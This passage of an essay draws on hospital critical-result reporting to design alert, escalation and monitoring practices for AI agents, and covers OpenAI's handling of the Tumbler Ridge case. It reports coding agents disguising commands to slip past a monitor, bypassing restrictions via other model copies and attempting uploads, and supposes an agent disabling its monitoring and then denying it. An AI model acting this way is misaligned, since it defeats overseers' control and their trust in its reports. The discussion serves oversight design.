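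For slower results, the main risk is that nobody passes them on. In a statement cited by the insurer ProAssurance, American pathologists considered tissue diagnoses, such as an unexpected cancer in a biopsy, and concluded that most harm comes from never communicating the diagnosis rather than from missing a narrow time limit. Their consensus statements, reproduced by Guideline Central (2011), therefore recommend a separate policy for these diagnoses with its own time frame. A lower urgency level needs a deadline, even one that is days away, and a check that the message arrived, or people will use it to put off things they would rather not deal with.

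There is little direct evidence that urgency levels improve responses. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals whose ordering software warned about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted them by severity, and 34% at the hospital that did not. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may have blocked those orders, leaving doctors no way to override the warnings. If so, the comparison is weak evidence that sorting made doctors pay more attention.

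### Severity levels for AI agents

Santrach's question works well for an agent's warnings about problems it finds. If a disk will fill up in an hour and stop a hospital's booking system, the agent should wake an engineer. If it will fill up in three weeks, a ticket with a due date is enough. The fault is the same in both cases, so the agent has to estimate the time left as well as the damage.

Most approval requests can wait in a queue that a person clears a few times a day. The exceptions are requests where delay does harm, such as an agent's request to shut off an account that an intruder is using.

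The best-documented severity levels for flags about an agent's own conduct come from OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents, which the company described in March 2026. The monitor, one of OpenAI's most capable models, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and rates suspicious behaviour by severity. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The roughly 1,000 alerts it sent to people over five months were of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. More serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

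A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. The behaviours OpenAI found included agents disguising commands to get them past a monitor, calling other copies of the model to get around a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. By March 2026 the company had seen no sabotage and no scheming (an agent covertly pursuing its own goal).

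An empty top level is hard to interpret. If at least ten million of the monitored sessions were independent and the monitor caught every top-level case, finding none would put the true rate below about 3 in ten million, with 95% confidence. But the monitor may have missed some cases, and the count can't show how many. An empty level also means that nobody has yet had to respond to a real top-level alert. Hospitals rarely have this problem because their laboratories find critical results every day.

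OpenAI's levels rank severity, while Lundberg's rank urgency, and a problem can rank high on one and low on the other. Suppose a reviewer learns that an agent lied about its test results last week. This is severe, but the session is over, and a careful investigation tomorrow will do more good than a hurried one tonight. If an agent is uploading a customer's files right now, 30 minutes is too long to wait even if the upload is an innocent mistake, because the files will be public by then. When harm happens that fast, a program has to pause the agent first, and the person who gets the alert then decides whether to let it continue. Some hospitals also separate the most extreme results from other critical ones, as Northwell Health in New York does with a "hypercritical" level.

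### The Tumbler Ridge decision

A mass shooting in Canada shows what can happen when a serious case doesn't meet the test for urgency. The case involved a person using a chatbot, not an autonomous agent, but the steps were similar: software raised a flag, people reviewed it, and someone had to decide whether to tell anyone else.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. According to DW, on 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school,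 before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers had considered whether the user's account broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the banned user had opened a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

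By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers may refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. If so, checking accounts banned under the old criteria against the new ones might have helped, because a person who seemed dangerous eight months ago may still be dangerous. A hospital that lowers a limit gains little from rereading last year's blood tests.

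How far the written threshold was to blame is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's claim that the review team recommended telling the police and that management refused. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the reviewers thought the case serious enough to report under the existing rules, and better criteria might not have changed the outcome. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves. A journalist has published some of the conversations (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*), but by late October OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler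 Ridge shooting*).

There are serious objections to simply lowering the threshold for calling the police. O'Leary points to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, most of whom do nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that people discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and when they are angry or afraid, and that software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. The company made these arguments while defending its own decision, but false alarms are still a problem.

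Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack, and that the software flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the others. It flags 45 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people. If reviewers then dismiss 99% of the harmless cases and keep 90% of the real ones, the police hear about 500 harmless people and about 40 attackers. If reviewers instead dismiss only 90% of the harmless cases and keep 95% of the real ones, the police hear about two more attackers and 4,500 more harmless people. Preventing two massacres could justify many needless police visits, but 4,500 visits would frighten people and might put some of them in danger. Other people would also learn not to confide violent thoughts to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

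An intermediate level changes this trade-off because its response is less drastic. OpenAI has since described several steps short of contacting the police. Cases with signs of serious harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April 2026 the company was about to let adults name a trusted contact. But OpenAI still refers cases to the police only when the risk is imminent and credible. The new criteria require less evidence of a plan, but they don't specify who outside the company should hear about a threat that is credible but not imminent.

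In June 2025, an urgency level for such threats could have kept the case open after the ban. One person could have been responsible for reviewing it again by a set date and searching for new accounts. That search might have found the second account before the attack, and the behavioural experts who joined later could have reviewed both accounts together. OpenAI could also have agreed with Canadian authorities on a slower channel than an emergency call, for people trained to assess threats. It promised direct points of contact with Canadian police only after the shooting.

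Such a level could not have made up for what OpenAI didn't know. The ban ended the conversations on the first account, and a person can plan an attack without mentioning it to a chatbot again. Parental notices didn't exist until the autumn of 2025, and they depend on linked accounts. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report. Whether one telephone call could have prevented the attack, as the province argues, depends on what officers would have found and what powers they had to act.

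A company that monitors its own agents has an easier version of this problem. The logs usually belong to the company, so a second look intrudes less on privacy, although they may contain customers' data. The company can also pause an agent for a day or take away its network access while someone investigates. If the alert is false, the company has lost a day's work.

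## Checking a result before raising the alarm

Checking a result first can prevent some false alarms, but it delays treatment for patients who really are in danger. For decades, most laboratories reran every critical result before calling. The evidence is now largely against this practice, mainly because the second run repeats the wrong part of the process.

### How damaged blood cells produce a false result

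About 99% of the body's potassium is inside cells, but the laboratory measures the potassium in the liquid around them. If red blood cells burst during collection or transport, their potassium spills into that liquid. The analyser then correctly measures a high level in the tube that isn't present in the patient.

This bursting is called haemolysis. *Hemolysis Holdup* (Lehman, 2017) attributes about a quarter of rejected laboratory specimens to it. Haemolysis is most common in emergency departments, and drawing blood through an intravenous line makes it more likely than using a needle. Modern analysers can score the damage to a sample, but the laboratory can't use the score to work out how much potassium to subtract, so it has to ask for new blood.

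A second blood sample often gives a different result. *Hyperkalemia or Not?* (Stephan, Riede and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,440 patients at an emergency department in Basel whose first potassium result was 5.0 mmol/L or more, about the upper limit of normal, and who had a second sample taken the same day. In 864 of them (35%) the second result was normal, and 597 of those 864 first samples showed haemolysis. The highest result in the study, 29.9, may have been one of the false ones. However, the false-alarm rate for critical results could be very different from 35%. Half of the first results in the study were 5.4 or lower, which few hospitals would report by telephone, and doctors may have ordered second samples mostly when they doubted the first. Some patients' potassium may also have actually fallen between samples.

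Potassium can also leak out of intact cells when cold slows the pump that moves it in. *Spurious Hyperkalemia Without Hemolysis* (Umińska, Wieczorek-Breitzke and Ćwiklińska, 2026) describes a healthy 63-year-old man in Poland whose potassium measured 6.4. A new sample the next day measured 1.3 lower. Staff at his doctor's practice had been refrigerating blood until the courier came, to protect it from the summer heat. When the researchers refrigerated samples from 17 other patients, potassium rose by an average of 5% after four hours and 20% after eight. The analyser's damage score stayed at zero throughout, so the automatic check for haemolysis would have passed every sample.

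Errors like these are easier to prevent than to detect. *Survey of critical value reporting and reduction of false-positive critical value results* (Dighe, Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports more than 730 responses from a wide range of hospitals, and a common complaint was false critical results from outpatients. The paper also showed that transporting and processing samples more carefully could reduce the problem. Figures from York Hospitals in England suggest how large the effect might be. Some doctors' practices there spun their samples in a centrifuge, which separates the cells from the liquid, before sending them. Of 1,457 such samples in one December, 0.5% had a potassium of 5.5 or more, compared with an average of 2.3% for all samples. Practices that own a centrifuge may have healthier patients, so the centrifuge may not explain the whole difference.

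### Running the same tube again

Repeat testing usually means running the same tube through an analyser a second time. This made sense in the 1970s, when analysers were less precise and laboratories ran many tests in duplicate. Peter Howanitz, a laboratory director in Brooklyn, told Paxton that the practice had simply carried over (*Critical value repeats*, 2010).

*Utility of repeat testing of critical values* (Lehman, Howanitz and colleagues, 2014) reports a College of American Pathologists study that asked each of 86 laboratories for 40 repeated critical results for each of four tests: potassium, glucose, white cells and platelets. More than 99% of the results were still critical the second time, according to a summary by Higgins (2014), *Critical lab results*. Yet 61% of the laboratories always repeated critical chemistry results. The median delay from repeating a test was at least 10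 to 14 minutes in a quarter of laboratories, and at least 17 to 21 minutes in a tenth. One laboratory in five reported a case in the past year in which clinicians believed that the delay had harmed a patient's care. That figure depends on the memory of whoever filled in the form, but repeating the tests had little benefit to justify the delay.

Other laboratories found much the same. In *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*, Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012) reviewed 25,553 repeated results and found errors in 2.6% of the initial ones. Geaghan (2015) points out in *When Less Is Better* that about 85% of those errors were in results outside the range the analyser can measure directly.

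Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, reached a similar conclusion from 601 repeats at a Chinese hospital. The two runs differed by more than the allowable error in 2.1% of results inside the analyser's range and 41.4% of those outside it, so they recommend repeating only the second group. But their data also gives a reason to telephone those results before repeating them, because all 12 out-of-range results that differed by more than the allowable error were still critical on the second run. Eleven were glucose levels that started above 44 mmol/L, well over the hospital's critical limit of 30, and rose further when staff diluted the sample and ran it again. The doctor eventually needed the accurate number, but the repeat didn't change whether to call. Across the whole study, 24 results differed by more than the allowable error, and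 only five of them moved back across the critical limit.

Some laboratories have stopped routinely repeating critical tests. Kaiser's San Francisco laboratory did so in 2008 after reviewing 580 repeats, and saw no reportable problems with patient care in the next six months, though six months at one hospital is too short to rule out a rare harm. Elsewhere, *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* found that 91.3% of staff surveyed in Kuwaiti hospitals in 2018 and 2019 said they retested critical results before verifying them.

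A rerun detects only errors that arise inside the analyser, and modern analysers make few of them. The refrigerated blood would have given about 6.4 again. A rerun on the same machine can miss even some analyser errors because, as Howanitz told Paxton, spoiled reagents or a faulty calibration would affect both runs. In the 86-laboratory study, 91% of laboratories had a backup analyser for chemistry, but 79% repeated the test on the original machine.

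Bedside glucose meters are an exception. In one study that Geaghan cites, staff repeated about 80% of critical readings within ten minutes, and only 54.9% of the repeats agreed with the first reading within set margins. The error may well come from how staff collect blood from a fingertip, a step that a bedside repeat can include. Agreement was better when one staff member took both readings or both came from the same meter. That may reflect consistent technique, but two readings can also agree because both contain the same error.

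Beaumont Laboratory's *Outreach Un-Centrifuged Serum SST Tubes* (2017) gives a more discriminating procedure for samples from outside the hospital. If potassium is above 6.1, staff first look up the patient's earlier results. If those were normal, they rerun the sample on a different analyser, and if the result stays the same, they look for another tube from the same blood draw. Each step is more independent of the original measurement than the one before, but only a new draw would also rule out an error in taking the blood.

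### When a check is worth the wait

The cost rule for alerts can be adapted to checks. Let f be the share of alerts that are false, d the share of false alerts that the check catches, c the cost of a false alert, and h the average harm that waiting does when the danger is real. If the check never dismisses a real danger, it should come before the alert when

f × d × c > (1 − f) × h

Suppose, as before, that a false alert does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 50. If one critical result in 100 is an analyser error and a rerun catches them all, the rerun prevents an average of 0.01 units of harm per alert. A delay that raises the chance of the 50-unit harm by only 1 in 5,000 cancels that benefit. If 35 in 100 are false and a new sample exposes them all, the check is worthwhile until the delay raises the chance of that harm by about 1 in 90. New samples take longer than reruns, so even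 this check may be too slow for a patient who is deteriorating.

Lehman discusses a case in which doctors delayed treatment to check a high potassium result. A 72-year-old man with heart failure and kidney disease came to an emergency department feeling weak. His potassium was 7.4, but the laboratory noted that the sample was haemolysed. The emergency doctor assumed the result was false and ordered another test. A second doctor saw mild changes on his heart tracing that fitted high potassium, but held off treatment until the new result arrived. It was 8.4, and the man's heart stopped almost as soon as the laboratory called. He survived after resuscitation and dialysis.

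The laboratory was right to flag the doubt and test new blood. Lehman thinks the second doctor probably should have started treatment in the meantime, because the tracing supported the first result and the treatment carried little risk. In the formula, a precaution that takes little effort and is fairly safe lowers h, which makes a slow check acceptable. The laboratory can also call the doctor while it checks, and explain why the number is doubtful.

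### Emory's troponin results

The notification procedure, like a repeat test, can cause delay. Emory's laboratories discovered this while working with the emergency department to speed up troponin results. There was no agreed critical limit for troponin in the published literature, and only three of the six academic centres Emory consulted had one. Emory's own limit was low, about 0.05 ng/mL.

Results above the low limit had to wait for a technologist's call, so they took an average of 30 minutes to reach the patient's record, compared with three minutes for results that the software released automatically. The median for the telephoned results was only 11 minutes, so some very long waits must have raised the average. The limit was meant to get worrying results to doctors sooner, but they arrived later than the reassuring ones.

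Lusky reports that Emory raised the limit to 0.5 ng/mL and troponin calls fell from 167 a week to 43. About 124 results a week no longer had to wait for a telephone call. This was reasonable in the emergency department, where staff watched a tracking board. On a ward where nobody watches a board, the same change would replace a late call with a chart entry that might go unread, as the glucose result did in 1969.

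The new limit also delayed the highest results, from the patients most likely to be having a heart attack, until the call was made. Releasing every result immediately and telephoning afterwards would remove the delay at any limit. Software that handles an agent's warnings could similarly send one line immediately and the full incident report later. If it holds each warning until the agent has written the report, the most serious problems may take longest to reach anyone.

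### A second check for an agent

Suppose an agent watches a company's systems overnight and finds that the customer database seems to have lost half its records. Before waking an engineer, it could rerun the count, read the database's logs, or ask another model whether the warning looks right, and each of these checks catches different errors.

Running the count again helps if a network fault cut the first count short, but not if the agent has connected to an old test copy of the database, because then the count will be wrong every time. As with the refrigerated blood, the measurement is accurate but of the wrong thing.

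Checking the logs is closer to drawing a new blood sample, as long as the live database writes them and the agent reaches them by a separate route. If they show no deletions and normal customer traffic, the agent has probably counted the wrong copy. If they show a mass deletion at 2 a.m., it should call the engineer.

A second model helps most when the facts are right but their meaning is in doubt. For example, it might notice that a scheduled job archives old records on the first of each month. But if it sees only the first agent's count and summary, it can't tell that both came from the wrong database.

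Two similar models may also make the same mistake from the same evidence. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes train one model on another's output, so an unusual log format that misleads one model is more likely to mislead the other. Two copies of the same model are even more likely to share a mistake, just as rerunning a blood sample with the same bad batch of reagent can repeat an error. Using a model from another developer reduces this risk, but a misleading comment in a file can still fool both models if both read it.

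A second model filters out more false warnings when its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 warnings are false, and the second model accepts 95% of the real ones. If its errors are independent and it accepts only 10% of the false ones, 780 warnings reach the engineer and 20 of them (2.6%) are false. If it resembles the first model and accepts 60% of the false ones, 880 get through and 120 (13.6%) are false. The engineer can't use the models' agreement to tell the two cases apart, since both models agree on every warning that gets through. A team can find out which case applies by testing the second model on warnings that people have already investigated and counting how many of the false ones it accepts. The second model should receive the raw evidence without the first model's conclusion.

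The second model also dismisses 40 of the 800 real warnings in this example, so those are missed. Laboratories face a similar decision when a repeat result comes back below the limit. In the 86-laboratory study, about 85% then reported no critical result, and the rest still reported one. Donald Karcher, who also co-wrote the study, told Paxton that he might still report the first result and mention the second. Similarly, a team could move dismissed warnings to a less urgent level, where someone reads them the next morning, instead of deleting them.

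If the records are still disappearing, the agent or its software can suspend whatever is deleting them while the check runs. This pause is like early treatment for high potassium. The pause should be limited to steps that are easy to undo, because suspending the wrong job could stop customers from using the service.

### When an agent reports on itself

An analyser makes errors, but it doesn't make more of them because a particular result would lead someone to switch it off. When an agent reports on its own conduct, its errors can be related to what it did. The misunderstanding that led it to break a rule may also lead it to report that it kept the rule. An agent may learn to hide failures, too, if people or software reward it during training for appearing to have finished a task.

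The problem is worst when the question is about the monitoring itself. OpenAI has found its own coding agents disguising commands to get them past a monitor. Suppose an agent is told to speed up a slow job, takes this as permission to switch off the monitoring software, and then denies having done so. Whether it misunderstood the instruction or is hiding what it did, anyone who relies on its answer will wrongly believe the monitoring is working.

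An agent's admission that it did something wrong is stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose an agent tampers with its monitoring in one session in 1,000, admits it half the time when asked, and falsely confesses in one innocent session in 10,000. An admission then raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to about 83%, while a denial lowers it only to 0.05%. If agents that tamper always deny it, a denial doesn't lower the probability at all. So a company should act on an agent's report that it made a mistake, but not cancel an investigation just because the agent says nothing went wrong.

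An agent's own report is enough to raise a warning about a problem outside the agent, such as a full disk or a leaked password, if a person can easily check the claim and a false alarm would do little damage. It is also enough when the agent asks for help or reports its own error. But the absence of a warning shouldn't count as evidence of safety, because the agent may have overlooked the problem.

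A separate monitor needs to check whether the agent stayed within its permissions, whether it changed its own oversight, and whether it completed the work it reported as done. The monitor should also check the missing customer records if the agent had permission to delete them, since the agent may have caused the loss it is reporting. The agent can decide to request approval, but separate software should show the user the exact command and what it would affect. Otherwise the user is approving the agent's description, which may leave out the dangerous part.

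The monitor has to be separate from the agent in practice, so it should read records the agent can't edit, and the agent should have no permission to change the monitor's settings or switch it off. If both are built on the same model, the monitor may share the agent's blind spots, so the team should test it on violations the agent failed to report. The monitor also needs to send a regular signal that it is running, with an alert to a person if the signal stops. In a simple version of this, Emory's laboratory software prints a list of uncompleted critical calls every seven minutes, or a page saying there are none, so staff can tell if the program has stopped working.

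## Getting the message to someone who can act

The 1969 glucose result reached the ward within two hours, but nobody who could treat the patient read it in time. Telephoning a result prevents this only if the call reaches someone who can act on it and hears it correctly. Surveys and a few trials have measured how well hospitals do this.

### Who takes the call and how long it takes

*Notification of critical results* (Valenstein, Wagar and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 3,545 notifications from 121 laboratories. In 89% of cases, the laboratory first called a licensed caregiver, such as a doctor or nurse (*Study findings in brief*, CAP Today, 2008). Valenstein told Paxton that calls to secretaries and ward clerks saved very little time and were less likely to include read-back (*Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit*, 2008).

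Hospitals have disagreed about whether a clerk may take a critical-result call. Howanitz, the Brooklyn laboratory director, argued in 2006 that insisting on speaking to a doctor delayed care, and that a clerk should be able to take the call. His hospital, SUNY Downstate, told whoever answered that a critical result for a named patient was waiting in the computer. A written policy from SUNY Downstate, however, requires that a physician, a physician extender or a nurse take the call, and explicitly excludes clerks.

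It is less clear whether to call a doctor or a nurse. Valenstein's example is a blood culture that shows bacteria. A doctor who gets the call learns of the infection sooner, but often has to ask a nurse which drugs the patient is taking before prescribing an antibiotic. A nurse can collect that information first and then phone the doctor. Valenstein did not know which was better and thought it too early to set a standard.

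Calling the doctor who ordered the test also causes problems in teaching hospitals, where junior doctors often swap duties. A doctor covering for a colleague overnight may order a test but no longer be responsible for the patient when the result arrives. The laboratory then has to make a second call.

The typical laboratory in Valenstein's study took five minutes to notify someone once the test was complete. Small and rural hospitals were faster, perhaps because their laboratory staff have fewer people to call and know how to find them. The typical notification came 56.5 minutes after the blood draw, so even an instant call would have saved less than a tenth of the total. Valenstein concluded that arguing over minutes was a mistake. This conclusion doesn't carry over well to AI agents, because a monitor can score an action within seconds, so most of the delay may come from waiting for a person.

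Typical times also hide the slowest calls. Fantz describes a laboratory whose average met its 15-minute target although 7% of its calls did not. She recommends a target such as 95% of calls within 15 minutes. Around 2006, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston was making about 40,000 critical calls a year, with a limit of 40 minutes. If 1% were late, that would be 400 late calls a year. Paxton (2006), in *Critical thinking on critical values*, says the hospital's laboratory directors read a daily report to find and investigate the slow calls.

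### Outpatients and nights

An earlier College of American Pathologists study (Howanitz et al., 2002) covered 623 institutions. Contacting a caregiver took 6.1 minutes for hospital patients and 13.7 minutes for outpatients, and laboratories gave up on about 5% of calls.

A laboratory can telephone the ward staff about a hospital patient, but an outpatient may be at home with the doctor's office closed until morning. Fantz adds that critical results are rarer among outpatients but more likely to be unexpected. Kent Lewandrowski of Massachusetts General described the kind of case that leads to lawsuits, in which a laboratory leaves a dangerous clotting result on a doctor's answering machine, the office is closed for a four-day weekend, and the patient bleeds to death. He had also seen outside laboratories make a couple of calls in the evening and leave the rest to a customer service department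 that opened the next day.

Even a hospital patient's usual doctor is likely to be off duty at night, so an up-to-date list of who is covering matters more to the laboratory than the name on the request form. MU Health's *Reporting Critical Values and Significant findings* tells staff to ask the switchboard for the unit's on-call provider if they can't reach anyone within 10 minutes.

For outpatients, staff at the Zhejiang hospital first telephone the patient or a relative, using a number that every outpatient gives at registration. If that fails, they try the doctor who ordered the test, and then the hospital's emergency centre. A patient reached by phone can go to an emergency department without waiting for the doctor's office to open.

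Laboratories sometimes report critical results faster for outpatients than for inpatients. In the *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories*, from China, the median reporting time was 8 minutes for outpatients and 10 for inpatients, perhaps because laboratories had fewer outpatient results to report. The most common reason for an unreported outpatient result was a request form without the clinician's contact details, which the clinic can most easily add before the specimen leaves. Similarly, a company could refuse to start an overnight agent until the duty list names a reachable person for every system the agent can change.

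### Pagers, text messages and call centres

Calling takes laboratory staff away from testing, so hospitals have tried software that alerts the doctor automatically and call centres whose staff make the calls instead. Liebow, Derzon and colleagues found nine usable studies of these methods for their 2012 review, *Effectiveness of Automated Notification and Customer Service Call Centers*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Kuperman in Boston and Etchells in Toronto led randomised trials of automatic paging. Park in Seoul and Piva in Padua each studied a hospital before and after it introduced automatic text messages. The other five studies were about call centres, and the table shows four of those studies.

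| Study | New channel | What it measured | Old practice | New channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuperman, Boston | Pager | Median time from result to treatment order | 96 min | 60 min |
| Etchells, Toronto | Pager | Median time from result to written order | 39.5 min | 16 min |
| Park, Seoul | Text message | Median time from alert to acknowledgement | 213 min | 74.5 min |
| Piva, Padua | Text message and screen alert | Mean time from detection to acknowledgement | 30 min | 11 min |
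| Los Angeles County–USC | Call centre | Mean notification time | 38 min | 10 min |
| Geisinger, Pennsylvania | Call centre | Calls completed within 30 min | 50% | 95.5% |
| University of Maryland | Call centre | Calls completed within an hour | 76.7% | 95.7% |
| Health plan, western US | Call centre | Results reported within an hour | 49.2% | 100% |

Every hospital in the table improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Etchells's trial covered only 165 critical results, and response times varied so much that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. Technicians also kept telephoning the ward, so the trial tested adding a pager to the call, not replacing the call. Park compared 2001 with 2005–2006, and much else in the hospital may have changed in between.

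Kuperman's result is statistically stronger, although it rests on only 192 alerts. The system also relied on people. If the doctor didn't acknowledge the page within 15 minutes, the border of a computer screen on the ward turned red to alert the nurses, and after 30 minutes a telephone operator called the ward. Of the 94 automatic alerts, doctors reviewed 65, nurses reviewed seven, and operators had to pass on the other 22, nearly a quarter, which might otherwise have reached nobody.

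The reviewers recommended call centres but made no recommendation for or against automatic alerts. Their rules required more than one study of "good" quality for a recommendation, and call centres had two while automatic alerts had only Etchells's trial. The recommendation therefore doesn't mean that call centres outperformed automatic alerts in a direct comparison.

According to CDC's *Effective practices for the timely and accurate reporting*, a random call-centre report would be faster than a random manual one 88.6% of the time, while an automatic alert would be faster 61.8% of the time. These figures don't establish that call centres are faster than automatic alerts, because each compares a new channel with the practice it replaced, and those practices differed. The call-centre studies also stopped timing when somebody received the message, whereas both paging trials continued until a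 doctor wrote an order, a longer period over which the channel has less influence.

Geisinger had no reliable way of tracking its calls in 2006, so the 50% baseline used to judge its call centre is doubtful. The later figure used a stricter standard that counted only calls to licensed caregivers. With both problems, the real improvement could be larger or smaller than the reported one. The centre also employed the equivalent of 21 full-time staff, which a small hospital could not afford.

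One of the two "good" studies, from the western health plan, covered only routine outpatient tests, but the reviewers' recommendation is for hospital patients. The other, from Maryland, measured the new call centre for about two weeks and left out two days when nobody staffed it. The fifth study, from an unnamed hospital, may well describe the same call centre as the Maryland study. Both report a centre that opened on 28 April 2008 and a baseline of 76.7% with the same day-to-day variation.

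Liebow and colleagues estimated that call centres made the odds of a timely report about 22 times higher. Maryland's own percentages imply odds only about seven times higher. A sevenfold increase would still be a large improvement, but I wouldn't rely on the 22-fold estimate when planning a service.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a hospital in Singapore that replaced a call centre with text messages, which escalated to a more senior doctor after ten minutes. The median response time rose from 7.3 to 11 minutes. However, the old measurement stopped when anyone at the ordering location answered, and the new one only when a doctor did, so the reviewers excluded the study. The text messages may have been slower partly because they had to reach a doctor, who was better placed to act on the result.

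There seems to be no newer randomised trial comparing secure messaging with telephone calls. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly staff at a large Chinese hospital acknowledged alerts in its computer system, but it does not compare channels. The telephone can also work well. *Critical insights* (Haji, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a laboratory in Multan, Pakistan, reported at least 6,130 of 6,152 critical blood results by telephone within its 30-minute limit.

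For agents, Kuperman's arrangement seems the safest to copy. Software sends the alert immediately, and a person steps in if nobody responds. That person also needs access to the evidence. Liebow and colleagues warn that call-centre staff may be unable to answer a doctor's questions, which means another call to the laboratory.

### Read-back

Speaking a result introduces errors that printing it does not. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) asked people who took laboratory calls to repeat the message, and found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). At that rate, the 40,000 calls a year at Massachusetts General would include about 1,400 errors. Many would be harmless, but a wrong patient name or a misplaced decimal point might cause harm.

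Read-back works because the caller has the result in front of them and can compare it with what they hear. It can't catch an error that was already in the laboratory's record, such as a result filed under the wrong patient, because what the nurse reads back will match the record.

In Valenstein's study, 96% of calls included read-back. It was slightly less common at institutions without a standard script, and only about half of institutions had a script. In the Chinese survey, only 54.1% of laboratories recorded that the recipient had repeated the result, although recipients at other laboratories may have repeated it without this being recorded. Wake Health's *Critical Results of Tests and Diagnostic Procedures* also instructs staff to prevent mishearing by saying "one six" instead of "sixteen", which can sound like "sixty".

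Read-back takes time, which may limit how often people use it. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 staff at a public hospital, who strongly agreed that read-back would help when asking a colleague to do an important task that affects a patient's safety. But they saw lack of time as a barrier, especially the nurses. Doctors and nurses also found it hard to decide which messages needed read-back.

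### Choosing who receives an agent's escalation

Many agents report to whoever started the task, as a laboratory might call the doctor who ordered the test. Suppose an analyst starts an agent at 5 p.m. to move customer data to a new system. At 2 a.m. the agent finds that the live billing server is running out of disk space, and that it could free some by deleting old payment logs. The analyst is asleep and isn't allowed to delete payment logs. A support engineer is awake but can only pause jobs. The agent should alert the database engineer on duty, who can approve the deletion.

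To find that engineer, the software needs a list of who is on duty for each system and what each person may approve. It should look up the name when it sends the alert, because a name the agent saved at 5 p.m. may be out of date by 2 a.m. The analyst can have a copy to read in the morning.

Valenstein's reason for calling a nurse first was that the nurse could collect the facts the doctor would need. An AI agent can collect many of those facts itself and send them with the request, so there is less need for an intermediary.

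A monitor's flag about the agent's conduct should go to someone other than the analyst using the agent. The analyst may have told the agent to do what raised the flag, or may be too eager to finish the job to judge the flag fairly. The agent shouldn't choose the reviewer, because if its training rewards finished tasks, it could learn to ask whoever approves requests most readily.

### What the message should contain

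A reviewer who has just woken up needs to know what happened, what the evidence is, what to decide and by when, and what will happen if they don't answer. Here is a poor message about the billing server:

> Hi! While working on the migration I noticed some storage issues on the server. I looked at several options, and cleaning up old files seems like the best approach. Is it OK to go ahead?

The engineer could easily say yes to this. It sounds like routine tidying, and it doesn't mention that the files are payment logs or that customers are about to be affected. A better message about the same event would be:

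> I need a decision by 3:10 a.m. on whether to delete 60 GB of payment logs from the live billing server or pause the customer-data migration. At 2:10 a.m. the server had 15 GB free, and the migration uses 10 GB an hour, so the disk will be full at about 3:40 and customers will then be unable to pay. Disk readings since midnight are here (link). The logs date from January to June, and the full list of files is here (link). A search found no backup, so deletion would be permanent. Deleting the logs lets the migration finish by 6 a.m. as planned. Pausing the migration keeps the logs but delays the launch of the new system. If nobody answers by 3:10, the migration will pause and the logs will stay.

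The decision and the deadline come first because a phone's lock screen may show only the first line. The deadline is half an hour before the disk fills, which leaves time to carry out the decision. If the agent had asked for an answer by 3:40, a "yes" at 3:39 might have come too late.

The last line of the message matters most if the engineer sleeps through the alert. The agent should pause the migration, because a pause is easy to undo and deleting the only copy of the logs is not. That line also lets the engineer decide whether the launch date is worth getting up for. Some problems have no safe default, such as when both waiting and acting could destroy data. The agent should then say so in the message, send it earlier, and use a channel that is harder to ignore.

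Hospitals have a similar format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), which the laboratory in Multan uses to structure its calls. SBAR has no separate place for a deadline or for what happens if no one responds. A laboratory may not need either, since it can't treat the patient and can only keep calling. An agent can often do something useful while it waits, and the reviewer needs to know what it will do.

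### Read-back for approvals

A written message can't be misheard, so asking the engineer to repeat it word for word would catch few errors. The bigger risk is that the engineer misunderstands what they are approving. An adapted read-back can test for this by asking the engineer to state what the action will do before the agent may carry it out.

For the billing server, the engineer might write "permanently delete the January to June payment logs from the live billing server". If they write "clear temporary files on the test server" instead, they have misunderstood the request, and the deletion should not go ahead. Software separate from the agent should compare what the engineer wrote with the exact command.

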